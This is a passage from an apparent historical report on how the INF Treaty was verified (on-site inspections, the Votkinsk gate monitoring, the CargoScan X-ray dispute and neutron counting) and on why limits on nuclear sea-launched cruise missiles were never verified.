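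Inspectors could not take photographs themselves. If something remained unclear, they asked the escort to photograph it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Within two hours of finishing, the team leader had to hand over a report in English and Russian with the counts, the measurements and any unresolved questions. The hosts could add comments, then both sides signed the report and each kept a copy. The team left the country within a day of returning to the airport.

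The time limits were generous for a small base. An American baseline team began inspecting Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in Byelorussia, at 4:01 a.m. on 2 July 1988 and declared itself finished about eight hours later, according to a chapter of Harahan's history posted on the FAS site.

### How the numbers came out

By May 1991 each side had destroyed a slightly different number of missiles from the one in the Memorandum that the leaders signed.

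| | United States | Soviet Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared for 1 November 1987 | 859 | 1,836 | 2,695 |
| After the corrections of May 1988 | 865 | 1,836 | 2,701 |
| Declared for 1 June 1988 | 846 | 1,846 | 2,692 |
| Eliminated by May 1991 | 846 | 1,846 | 2,692 |

The November Soviet total of 1,836 is the sum of 826 intermediate-range missiles, 926 shorter-range missiles and 84 undeployed SSC-X-4s, which the Memorandum lists separately. The June figures come from FAS. Between November and June, the SS-20 total rose from 650 to 654 and the number of SSC-X-4s fell from 84 to 80. Such changes are not suspicious in themselves, because the ban on production and flight-testing began only when the treaty took effect, and 36 SS-20s were still being manufactured in November. Harahan does not account for each change.

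The last two rows match, which shows that both sides destroyed the missiles they had declared. A missile left off the June list would also be absent from the final row, so the match doesn't show that the declarations were complete.

The two sides declared 7,771 treaty items in June 1988, counting launchers and equipment as well as missiles, but Harahan reports that inspectors recorded 7,681 in the baseline inspections. He does not explain the difference of 90. It could be innocent, because workers had already begun destroying missiles that summer and inspectors did not make a baseline visit to every listed plant. It could also be an error in Harahan's history.

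The best-documented disputes came before the first inspection. In the spring of 1988, American and Soviet officials met to settle practical details and found that they read parts of the treaty differently. Harahan writes that the Senate delayed its final debate until the two sides had resolved these points in an Agreed Minute. The Minute's terms suggest that the negotiators worried about what inspectors might be kept from seeing. It confirms that inspectors may search every building inside a site's outer boundary, and forbids either side from using "technical corrections" to redraw a site diagram and leave a building outside that boundary. It also obliges the owner to satisfy an inspector who can't tell what type of missile is in a canister.

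The treaty created the Special Verification Commission to handle later disputes, and it first met in Geneva in June 1988. Either side could call a meeting to raise a question about compliance or propose better procedures. The commission had no neutral members, and the two delegations took turns presiding, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed. It was useful for procedure, and in December 1989 it produced a detailed agreement on inspection equipment, notifications and logistics.

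Officials praised the inspections in public, but their praise is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In December 1988 Lajoie told a Latvian reporter that the Soviet Union was fulfilling the treaty "irreproachably", and the British minister called the system satisfactory. The protocol forbade inspectors to reveal what they learned without their government's permission, and the commission's work was confidential. The US and Soviet governments also wanted the treaty to look successful while they negotiated a larger one on strategic weapons.

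### Where inspectors could not go

A short-notice team could visit declared bases and support facilities, including those since closed, but no other site, however suspicious. If American analysts had seen a strange convoy enter an unlisted depot in the Urals, the United States could have raised the matter in the commission but could not have sent a team.

Detecting a hidden force was therefore left to satellites and other intelligence. PSR's *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (2021), a Soviet-era American study dated by its later posting online, had described inspections in general as "an adjunct--not as an alternative" to national technical means, because access depends on the other side's cooperation. It said inspections could, among other things, clear up ambiguities that those means had revealed. According to Harahan, Frank Carlucci, by then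 Secretary of Defense, told senators in 1988 that the next treaty, on strategic weapons, would probably require some form of challenge inspection.

The treaty excluded missile production facilities from baseline, closeout and short-notice inspections, even when they were on the list. Permanent monitoring at the gates made up for this at one plant in each country, but those plants made ballistic missiles or their rocket motors, and the treaty provided no equivalent for cruise missiles. Soviet inspectors could inspect the San Diego plant that had made the GLCM's launchers, but not the plants that had made the missile.

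The gap was even wider for Soviet cruise missiles. The Memorandum defined a missile production facility as one that made solid-fuel ballistic missiles in the banned ranges or "existing types" of GLCM. The only existing type was the American one, because the SSC-X-4 had never entered service. The Memorandum therefore names two American GLCM factories, in Florida and California, and no Soviet one, although it lists 84 finished SSC-X-4s at a depot in Latvia. The United States could inspect the depot and watch the missiles being cut up, but the treaty did not require the Soviet Union to say where it had built them.

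## How were permitted missiles told apart from banned ones?

The INF Treaty did leave inspectors with one pair of missiles that were hard to tell apart, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The SS-25 was an intercontinental missile whose range of about 10,500 kilometres was well above the treaty's upper limit, and the Soviet Union intended to keep building it. Both missiles travelled by road in sealed launch canisters. According to FAS, American negotiators feared that a canister supposedly holding an SS-25 might conceal an SS-20. Under checks agreed by the two governments, inspectors measured and X-rayed the missiles at the factory gate, and measured the neutrons coming from the warheads at the bases.

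### Why the treaty allowed a similar stage

A large ballistic missile has several rocket motors, called stages, that burn one after another. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Harahan describes the two missiles' first stages, canisters and railcars as similar. The SS-20's second stage was slightly shorter, at 2.87 metres compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's.

Article VI bans both sides from producing any stage of an intermediate-range missile, so the SS-25's first stage could have caused a dispute every time one left the factory. Article VI.2, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, makes an exception. A party may build a ground-launched ballistic missile outside the treaty's limits with one stage that resembles a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two stages are not interchangeable and no other stage resembles one from the banned missile. Because the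 SS-20 had only two stages, this limit meant that inspectors could always tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage.

In return, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive verification. American inspectors could monitor the gates of the SS-25 assembly plant for up to 13 years. Any canister of the type used to launch an SS-20 counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved that it was empty or held something else. When the Soviet Union converted an SS-20 base to the SS-25, inspectors could return at short notice and use radiation detectors on the canisters.

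Inspectors had no right to visit SS-25 bases that had never housed a banned missile. For these bases, Article XII gave the United States the right to a better view from space, for three years at most. It could make six requests a year, each naming a base. Within six hours of a request, the Soviet side had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and park the missiles outside on their launchers, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request. Satellites could then count the launchers and check their shape, but they could not see into a canister.

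### The gate at Votkinsk

The SS-25 came from the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city near the Urals. The same plant had assembled the SS-20. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside its gate, watched the traffic day and night, and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. Harahan reports that employees of an American contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, filled as many as 23 of the 30 places.

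The United States assembled no missile with a look-alike stage, so it had no equivalent plant for Soviet inspectors to monitor. For reciprocity, the treaty let them monitor Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. The plant still produced other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles left it each week.

Inspectors at both gates first sorted the traffic by size. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in Geneva on 21 December 1989, sets out the detailed rules. At Votkinsk, any railcar shorter than 14 metres could leave once an infrared system had measured it. The same limit applied to the cargo section of a truck. For anything longer, Soviet officials gave half an hour's notice and declared whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. If they declared that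 it did not, the inspectors looked inside to confirm this; otherwise, they had to establish which kind of missile it was.

The 14-metre figure was the agreed length of an SS-20 without its front section. It came from a gap in the Agreed Minute of May 1988, in which the United States accepted that it would not inspect shipments smaller than an SS-20 launch canister. An SS-20 without its canister and front section was smaller than that, so it could have left the plant unexamined. The Soviet side gave an assurance that no shipment between the two sizes would leave. At first, inspectors could not check this, because the United States had agreed not to inspect shipments that small. The 1989 rules let them look into every vehicle long enough to carry such a shipment.

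Inspectors could have missed an SS-20 shipped in pieces. Each stage was shorter than 14 metres, so it could have left in a short railcar that nobody opened. The rules were written on the assumption that the Soviet Union would keep moving its SS-20s whole, as it had before the treaty. To exploit this gap, it would have needed another place to assemble the stages, which American intelligence would have had to find. The threshold at Magna was stricter because Soviet inspectors there were looking for a single Pershing stage. They could examine any cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

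The American inspectors at Votkinsk could have a missile canister opened up to eight times a year. The Soviet side removed the cover from the front end and left the missile in place while the Americans looked in and measured its stages. Harahan calls this right a deterrent to cheating, since the inspectors chose which canisters to open. The annual limit was a weakness because both sides could keep count. Once the inspectors had used their last opening of the year, the Soviet side could have known that the next canister would stay shut, so a careful team of inspectors would have kept one opening in reserve.

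### An X-ray of twenty centimetres

CargoScan, an American X-ray system beside the railway track, was meant to check every missile. A cable pulled the closed railcar past a narrow beam at about 18 centimetres a second, and detectors on the far side built up an image line by line. The inspectors wanted to see the length of the second stage, which differed by 20 centimetres between the two missiles. Each dot in the image corresponded to 7.2 millimetres, so the difference covered about 28 dots.

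The Soviet side did not want the Americans to see the rest of an intercontinental missile that was still in production. The Memorandum of Agreement therefore restricted the picture to the 307 centimetres of the second stage's cylindrical section, with margins of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Inspectors saw only a strip along the top of this section and another along the bottom, with everything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line hidden. The strips were enough to work out the stage's length because they showed the four places where the ends of the motor casing began to curve.

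Both sides checked that the scan stayed within these limits. Soviet staff marked the railcar to show where the beam should start and stop, and attached small radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted zone. If the beam had strayed outside it, the Americans had to erase the image in front of Soviet witnesses and scan again. If the machine broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile left without a scan, unless the Soviet side or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault.

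Because CargoScan was late, the inspectors at Votkinsk worked without it for about twenty months, relying on tape measures and the eight openings. Engineers installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and the Americans declared the system ready in February. Soviet officials disagreed, raising questions about storing data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. Lifflander, who was an inspector there, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about what such a powerful beam would do to the missile's solid fuel and which design details it might reveal.

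On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had it measured and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a nearby inspection building, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments argued. The Soviet Defence Ministry charged the plant for late deliveries during the delay, and Soviet staff told the Americans that the bill had reached $27,000.

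On 9 March the plant announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson protested that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty right to an image, and asked for the canister to be opened. The missile inside had three stages, which identified it as an SS-25. The railcar then left unscanned. Two more left the same day, and FAS records that the Americans inspected those by hand but could not X-ray them. Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

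Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the plant. They agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the Memorandum of Agreement allowed. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles. Lifflander writes that the American side classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still covered it in its 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, which Harahan cites.

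The dispute broke out ten weeks after the two sides had signed a text that specified the X-ray pulses to a tenth of a microsecond. More detail in the agreement would probably not have prevented it, because the Soviets objected to how the Americans would operate the machine and what they might learn from it. The Americans used their right to open a canister to check the first missile while the argument over the machine continued, but they had no comparable evidence about the other two.

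### Counting neutrons at the bases

Monitoring the factory could not reveal a retained SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister at a base. CargoScan could not be used at bases because it was part of a building, so short-notice inspectors needed a portable method. They could tell the missiles apart by their warheads, since the SS-20 had three and the SS-25 had one. The plutonium in warheads emits neutrons spontaneously, and some of them pass through the missile's nose and canister to a detector outside, which can count them. This method would not have worked at the Votkinsk gate, because missiles left the plant before they received their warheads.

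*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that the use of radiation detectors was the treaty's only verification provision to deal with the weapons' nuclear components. Inspectors could use the detectors only on a canister that the owner declared to hold a missile outside the treaty. They compared one known nuclear missile with another, which is easier than establishing whether a cruise missile has a nuclear warhead.

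The Soviet side had to trust the detectors before anyone could use them. Under the Memorandum of Agreement, the Americans brought in three, and the Soviet side chose one to buy and study for 30 days and could partly dismantle the other two. The Americans could not predict which one the Soviet side would take, so hiding a spying device in any of them would have been risky. The detectors then stayed in the Soviet Union, in tamper-evident containers inside a store that neither side could open alone.

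The next step was to establish what a genuine missile of each type looked like to the detector. In the summer of 1989 a special American team led by Commander John Williams, who had also led the team that measured the missiles in 1988, visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. The agreed procedure for these benchmarks was as follows:

1. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each.
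2. With a canister lying flat, Soviet staff took readings at 57 points on a grid no more than half a metre below its front end, at nine points along its top and at seven down one side. The two sides could add up to 24 further points.
3. They took two readings at every point. If these differed by more than 30 per cent, they took a third, and they averaged the two closest.
4. The benchmark for each point was the average for the two missiles of that type.
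5. The Americans chose one canister of each type to be opened, and looked inside to confirm that it held the right missile.

Without the last step, the Soviet side could have presented a disguised missile as the standard, and every later comparison would have been worthless. The results for the two types also had to differ clearly, both in the number of neutrons and in their pattern around the canister. Both sides signed the figures, and each kept a copy.

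On a later inspection, the team measured every SS-25 canister at the site. It chose up to ten points from the grid and up to four along the top, so the Soviet side could not know in advance which parts of a canister would be measured. A missile passed if every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark for the same point. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister and show the inspectors what was inside. After all the measurements, the team also picked one canister that the Soviet side had to open even if every reading had been within range.

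To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the SS-25 benchmark at one point is 100 counts, so the accepted range is 50 to 150. At the first canister, the detector gives 115 and then 125. These are within 30 per cent of each other, so the reading is their average, 120, which is 20 per cent above the benchmark, and the canister passes at this point. At the second canister, the readings average 300, which is 200 per cent above the benchmark, so the owner must open it. Three warheads would not emit exactly three times as many neutrons through the canister wall as one, because their positions and the material around them also affect the count. But if the difference is anywhere near that large, inspectors can easily tell three warheads from one even with a tolerance of 50 per cent.

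The tolerance could be generous because a failed measurement led only to an opening, not to a finding of violation. The owner of a permitted missile with an odd reading would lose some time and a little secrecy, but the inspectors would then see three stages or a single warhead and move on. If a high reading alone had counted as proof of cheating, the two governments would have had to argue about every unusual warhead and every faulty detector.

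The test depended on a physical difference that the owner could not easily remove and a reference measurement that both governments had accepted beforehand. The Soviet side could have tried to disguise an SS-20 by surrounding its warheads with neutron-absorbing material or removing two of the three, but it would then have had to imitate the SS-25's pattern at up to 14 points chosen by somebody else. This would have been difficult but perhaps not impossible, because the detector responded to the warheads and not to the missile beneath them. The reference measurement required Soviet cooperation while SS-20s still existed. The last SS-20 was destroyed in May 1991, after which nobody could have repeated the comparison.

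### How much one opened canister adds

The compulsory opening guarded against a trick that fooled the detectors. Its value depends on how likely inspectors are to choose the right canister. Suppose a share *f* of all the items is in violation and inspectors open *n* of them, each picked independently at random. One pick misses with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* picks miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

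1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose that one in twenty missiles leaving through the gate at Votkinsk was a disguised SS-20 (also an invented figure). Inspectors who opened eight canisters a year would have about a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of finding at least one. Over three years, 24 openings would raise the chance to about 71 per cent. This assumes that the plant cannot predict which canisters the inspectors will choose. If it shipped disguised missiles only after they had used all eight openings for the year, the chance would be zero, which was a good reason to want an X-ray of every missile.

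The formula is only approximate for small groups, because inspectors do not open the same canister twice. Counting directly is better for a base. Many SS-20 bases in the treaty's data had nine missiles, each in its canister. If a converted base held nine canisters and one concealed an SS-20, inspectors who opened one canister would have a one in nine chance of finding it, or about 11 per cent. If they opened two, the chance would be two in nine, or 22 per cent, whereas the formula gives 21 per cent.

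Repeated visits raise the chance of finding the hidden missile if it stays where it is. If each visit involves a new random choice, six visits would find it with probability 1 − (8/9)⁶, or about 51 per cent. But six visits to one base would have used up nearly a third of even the largest yearly quota.

The opening was therefore a weak check on its own. The neutron measurements provided most of the chance of detection because they covered every canister at the base. If they missed a disguised SS-20 one time in ten (another invented figure), the missile would escape both checks with probability 0.1 × 8/9, or about 9 per cent, and the inspectors would find it 91 per cent of the time. If the Soviet side had learned to defeat the detectors completely, the inspectors would find it only 11 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any sampled inspection, including one that samples computing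 jobs.

Even 11 per cent might have deterred a government with a lot to lose. An SS-20 found in an SS-25 canister, in front of Soviet escorts, would have been an unmistakable violation, while a single extra missile would have added almost nothing to the Soviet arsenal. Hiding enough missiles to matter would have required many such canisters, each giving inspectors another chance to discover the violation.

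## Why were limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles never verified?

Limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) would have required inspectors to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, whereas the neutron checks on the SS-25 compared one nuclear missile with another. The superpowers never agreed on a method. Scientists showed in 1989 that a detector could find a nuclear warhead through the wall of a launch tube. But no inspection plan could rule out missiles hidden on land, and the US Navy did not want inspectors on its ships. In 1990 the two governments settled for declaring how many nuclear SLCMs they planned to deploy. A year later both announced they would withdraw these missiles from their fleets, again without inspections.

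### Four versions of the Tomahawk

The US Navy planned to buy about 4,000 Tomahawks, 758 of them nuclear. All had the same length and diameter. The nuclear version could hit land targets about 2,500 kilometres away. Two conventional versions could hit land targets up to about 1,300 kilometres away, and a fourth version was for sinking ships. One conventional land-attack version carried a single 1,000-pound (450-kilogram) warhead and the other released 166 bomblets, according to *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a study for the US Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment.

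An inspector looking at a missile from outside could not see the difference in range, and that difference was shrinking. The Navy planned a smaller conventional warhead, and filling the freed space with fuel would extend the conventional missile's range by about half.

The superpowers could have avoided the problem by counting every Tomahawk as nuclear, much as SALT II had counted launchers. But this would have counted 4,000 American missiles as nuclear, more than five times the 758 nuclear SLCMs the United States planned to have. Under a ceiling of 1,000, for example, the Navy would have had to give up 3,000 missiles. Even if it had given up all the nuclear ones first, more than 2,200 of those would have been conventional.

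The INF Treaty banned the land-based missiles it covered, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that including conventional missiles and launchers had made monitoring much easier. The United States refused a similar ban on conventional missiles at sea because it already relied on conventional Tomahawks to attack ships and targets on land. It used them effectively in the 1991 Gulf War.

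The Soviet Union had less to lose. Its one long-range SLCM, the SS-N-21, existed only in a nuclear version, and only a few submarines carried it. Most other Soviet SLCMs were anti-ship missiles with ranges below 600 kilometres, and most of those could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

A limit on nuclear missiles alone would have been worth little if crews could quickly convert conventional ones. Rear Admiral Stephen Hostettler, who directed the American cruise missile programme in the 1980s, explained that turning a conventional Tomahawk into a nuclear one meant replacing the front third of the missile, which contained the guidance system as well as the warhead. Only depots on shore could do this, he said. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the conversion had to be done ashore.

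This was encouraging for inspectors, who could watch depots more easily than ships, but it was true only of existing designs. The Office of Technology Assessment described two ways to build a missile that crews could convert at sea. Designers could make the whole warhead section easy to swap, or leave room in a conventional warhead for an "insertable nuclear component", a small device that would make it nuclear. A crew could hide this device almost anywhere on a ship, and a little shielding would block its radiation. Neither side's long-range SLCMs were known to have these features. The office suggested research into a missile that inspectors could confirm was impossible to convert.

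### Three levels of inspection

*Verification of limits on long-range nuclear SLCMs* (Thomas, 1989), a detailed study of the options in the first issue of *Science & Global Security*, identified three difficulties: counting the deployed missiles, telling nuclear from non-nuclear ones, and finding secret factories or stockpiles. It compared plans with very few inspections, plans with frequent inspections of ships and submarines, and an intermediate plan based on factories and depots.

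With very few inspections, each side would have depended mainly on its satellites. It could have used them to count the ships able to fire SLCMs, and so to estimate the maximum number of missiles ready to fire, but for little else. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a cruise missile factory could look like any other light industrial plant, and the finished missiles did not need trucks of an unusual size or shape. A state could test a missile by flying it in circuits at a site that satellites had trouble watching.

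Frequent ship inspections would have shown whether the inspected ships were carrying nuclear missiles that day, but would not have found missiles stored on land. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a ship in port could load SLCMs within hours, so a clean inspection would soon have been out of date.

Thomas considered the intermediate plan reasonably effective. Inspectors would monitor the production of every long-range SLCM the agreement allowed and give each one a tag, a unique mark that nobody can copy. They would check the tags again when missiles returned to shore depots for maintenance.

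Tags make a limit on missiles easier to check. Without them, inspectors checking a ceiling of 500 missiles would need to locate every missile at the same moment, because the owner could otherwise hide some by moving them. If only 500 tags exist, a single untagged missile proves a violation, however many others the inspectors have seen. Proposals for chip identifiers rely on the same principle. Depot checks also fit what Hostettler had said about conversion. If only depots could convert a conventional Tomahawk, inspectors there would be well placed to notice a conversion.

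This plan was weak because a missile from a secret factory might never pass through a declared depot. Its owner could store it in one hidden building, maintain it in another and load it during a crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment raised this objection to any scheme in which inspectors read tags only at depots or during loading. To catch such missiles, inspectors would also have had to read tags on board ships.

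The technology was also immature. By 1992 only one tag had been fully developed and had survived specialists' attempts to defeat it. This was "glitter paint", whose reflective particles set in a random pattern that is extremely hard to reproduce. Inspectors would also have needed seals, which show whether somebody has opened a container or moved a tag. One idea was to wrap a missile's canister in a net of optical fibre that would reveal tampering with the warhead section but still let the missile launch. Seals suitable for cruise missile canisters were at an early stage of development. START's negotiators had considered and rejected tags and seals even for mobile ballistic missiles, which are much bigger and less numerous.

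Inspectors would have to confirm that a missile was conventional before tagging it. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed special buildings on shore, away from naval bases and factories, where inspectors could pass gamma rays through each missile. Uranium and plutonium absorb far more gamma rays than ordinary explosive does. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had simulated the test using a mock nuclear warhead, with concrete standing in for a conventional warhead and water for fuel. According to the study, such a test would be conclusive for the cruise missiles of the time. Under a total ban on nuclear SLCMs, the test would not have threatened any legitimate nuclear secrets, because no missile in the building was supposed to be nuclear.

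### The Black Sea experiment

The Soviet government wanted limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles and argued that inspectors could verify them. Fetter and von Hippel's *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* describes how it tried to prove this by inviting American scientists to measure the radiation from a real warhead. On 5 July 1989, a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, and Soviet colleagues boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a radiation detector. Neither superpower had knowingly let outsiders bring this kind of detector so close to one of its warheads before.

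The Soviet hosts told the scientists that the ship carried one nuclear warhead, in an SS-N-12 anti-ship missile in a forward launch tube. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the two teams used seven types of detector. The most informative was a portable instrument with a germanium crystal about six centimetres across. The Americans placed it on top of the tube, 73 centimetres from the warhead, and took readings for a total of 24 minutes. It registered 393 gamma rays a second there, 36 on the adjacent empty tube, and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away.

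A simple count like this works only at close range. The team estimated that the natural background at the tubes was about 22 counts a second, so the warhead contributed about 371. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance. With the same shielding in the way, the warhead's contribution at four metres would have been about

371 × (0.73 ÷ 4)² ≈ 12 counts a second.

The natural background varied by about that much from one part of the ship to another, so an inspector could not have been sure that the extra counts came from a warhead.

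The germanium detector was more useful because it also measured the energy of each gamma ray. Every radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, and the detector's readings from the *Slava* matched uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which make a nuclear explosion possible. Both are almost absent from ordinary objects, so even a weak signal at the right energies was strong evidence of a warhead. The detector also picked up uranium-232, which forms in reactors. Fetter and colleagues used the strength of the signals to calculate the greatest distance at which a ten-minute measurement could have detected each isotope.

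| Direction from the warhead | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 | Uranium-232 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the tube | 4 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| To the side | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4 m |
| In front, through the lid | 6 m | 12 m | 6 m |

An inspector would therefore have had to board the ship and stand close to each launcher. The Soviet teams also tried to detect the warhead from farther away. A large gamma-ray detector on a landing ship picked up nothing as the ship passed alongside the cruiser. Two helicopters with neutron detectors had more success, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990). The teams divided the cruiser into ten zones and compared the neutron count in each with an alarm level set three standard deviations above the expected background.

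At about 30 metres, the zone with the warhead gave 6.9 counts a second above background, well over the alarm level of 2.5. At 76 metres the excess was 2.9 and the alarm level 2.7, so the helicopter only just detected the warhead. During the closer pass, another zone near the end of the ship also just reached the alarm level. Random variation exceeds three standard deviations about 0.13 per cent of the time. With ten zones per pass, a helicopter would raise a false alarm for about one in every 80 ships without a warhead, even if its operators had estimated the background perfectly.

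The experiment showed that inspectors could confirm that a warhead was in a known place when its owner was not hiding it. The launcher stood in the open above the deck, and the tube had no added shielding. Fetter and colleagues considered how a cheater might hide the warhead. A thick layer of tungsten between the missile and the tube would have done so, and the *Slava*'s tubes had 12 centimetres of room for it. An inspector could have found the tungsten by looking into the tube or by testing whether gamma rays from an outside source passed through it. The crew might also have moved the warhead to a shielded box during the visit. The team did not think this was credible for American missiles, because refitting the warhead at sea would have made the missile unreliable.

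The helicopters' detectors would probably have missed a warhead made only with uranium, because they responded to neutrons from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that such a warhead would also give off weaker gamma rays. Belyaev and colleagues acknowledged that they had not dealt with concealment, and presented their system as only one part of a monitoring scheme.

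The two sides of the debate also disagreed about how much the gamma rays revealed. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead from their readings and found that many designs fitted equally well, with anything from three to six kilograms of plutonium. They concluded that the method could not reveal sensitive details. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that they had learned something about the warhead's composition and basic design. Both descriptions are fair. The readings showed that the plutonium was about 96 per cent plutonium-239 and that Soviet weapons contained uranium recycled from reactors, but they did not reveal the detailed design. A navy that wanted to reveal less could have insisted on a detector that recorded only a few narrow energy bands, as the team suggested.

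### How hard would it have been to cheat?

Most officials thought limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) would be nearly impossible to verify. Lewis, Ride and Townsend (1989), in *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, argued that secret production and deployment would be harder than people assumed. They proposed banning nuclear SLCMs completely, so that finding a single one would prove a violation, as under the INF Treaty's ban.

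Parmentola (1990), in *Using Shipboard Inspections to Monitor Limits on SLCMs*, examined where crews in the American fleet could hide extra Tomahawks. On frigates, destroyers, cruisers and battleships, no lift was large enough to bring one up from the lower decks. Nor could a crew turn a missile upright to pass it through a hatch, because it was more than six metres long and the decks were three to four metres apart. The remaining hiding places were the helicopter hangar, the torpedo room, the deck house and a few vertical shafts, all of which inspectors could check. On an attack submarine, they would need to check the torpedo room and tubes, which together held about 30 weapons, and a sample of the missiles in any vertical launch tubes.

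Larger ships were harder to search. An aircraft carrier had over 4,000 compartments, and Parmentola estimated that 200 people would need a day to search one carrier thoroughly. But only about 200 of the compartments could hold an SLCM, and carriers had no launchers for Tomahawks. Ammunition ships could store many missiles and bring them on deck, but there were only about a dozen. They could transfer missiles to other vessels at sea only in fairly calm water, and the Navy did not do this with Tomahawks. Warships' cranes could not load a Tomahawk into its launcher, so loading took place in port, and a new, stronger crane on a warship would have been a warning sign.

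The Office of Technology Assessment was less hopeful than Parmentola, mainly because it considered a different kind of cheating. Parmentola had shown that inspectors could be fairly confident about what a ship carried in peacetime. The Office accepted that inspections could monitor everyday deployments, though perhaps only with visits on board, but it worried more about missiles kept on land. A cheater could hide nuclear missiles before the agreement began, build more in a secret workshop, or convert conventional ones. Air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) could supply engines, guidance systems and possibly warheads.

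The inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on what the study called a choke point, a facility that every missile of a type had to pass through. The Office of Technology Assessment found no facility or test in the life of an SLCM that a determined cheater could not avoid. A cheater could bypass even the few places where workers fitted nuclear warheads to SLCMs by doing that work at another base or an industrial site, though it would have to accept weaker control over its warheads and perhaps a higher risk of accidents.

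Inspections at suspicious sites would have helped only a little. Inspectors would have needed at least several hours to arrive, and the hosts could have delayed them further by reporting trouble with an aircraft or a bus. A missile small enough to fit on an ordinary truck could have been moved by then. According to the study, inspections would still have had some value, because they would have forced a cheater to build and run a separate, secret system for making, storing and maintaining missiles.

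Whether this was good enough depended on how many hidden missiles would matter. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no plausible inspection scheme could reliably detect small numbers of illegal deployments. Some analysts feared that a few dozen nuclear SLCMs, fired without warning from quiet submarines, could destroy the American command network just before a larger attack. Others doubted that anyone would try, because a cruise missile needed about an hour to fly 500 miles (800 kilometres) and the submarines would have had to approach the American coast unnoticed. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles could deliver a surprise attack from farther away, with 15 minutes' warning or less. The office advised anyone worried about such small numbers to build a warning system instead of relying on arms control.

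### Ships with other work to do

The US Navy objected to inspections on board its ships for reasons that better detectors would not have changed. Its policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that a particular ship had nuclear weapons. This let its ships visit ports in countries where nuclear weapons were unpopular, and the Navy thought it also lowered the risk from terrorists. Public inspection results would have ended the policy. The policy had already caused trouble with New Zealand, which had barred American ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons and had withdrawn from its alliance with the United States.

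The policy may have hidden less from Moscow than from the foreign public. Belyaev and colleagues write that Soviet helicopters flew past NATO ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979 and detected nuclear weapons on some American ones. The ships they list include the aircraft carrier *America* and the frigate *Truett*.

The Navy was also concerned, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, that inspectors would learn where ships were vulnerable, how crews controlled damage, how submarines stayed quiet and what mix of weapons each vessel carried. Supporters of inspections thought these fears were exaggerated. They pointed out that the United States had agreed under START to let Soviet inspectors count warheads on missiles at American submarine bases, with covers over anything sensitive. But inspectors looking for cruise missiles would have had to see much more of the ship, because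 smaller missiles fit in more places.

Lempert thought the difficulty of telling the warheads apart was a less fundamental problem than the many important non-nuclear jobs that ships, submarines and bombers do. A missile silo has one purpose, so a treaty can limit silos and open them to inspectors without affecting much else. A destroyer that carries cruise missiles also hunts submarines and defends other ships against aircraft.

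Satellites could have verified a limit on launchers by counting them, but the limit would also have restricted other weapons. A destroyer's vertical launch tubes also fired anti-aircraft missiles, and a submarine fired Tomahawks through the same tubes as torpedoes. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that a limit low enough to restrict nuclear SLCMs would leave ships short of weapons for their other tasks, while a limit high enough to avoid this would hardly restrict nuclear SLCMs.

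### Declarations instead of limits

The dispute held up the START negotiations on strategic weapons until September 1989, when American and Soviet officials meeting in Wyoming agreed to set it aside. On 1 June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev announced that annual declarations would replace a limit. Each side would declare the largest number of nuclear SLCMs with ranges above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the following five years, and no declared number could exceed 880. The declarations would be "politically binding", so a country that broke one would face embarrassment but would not be violating the law.

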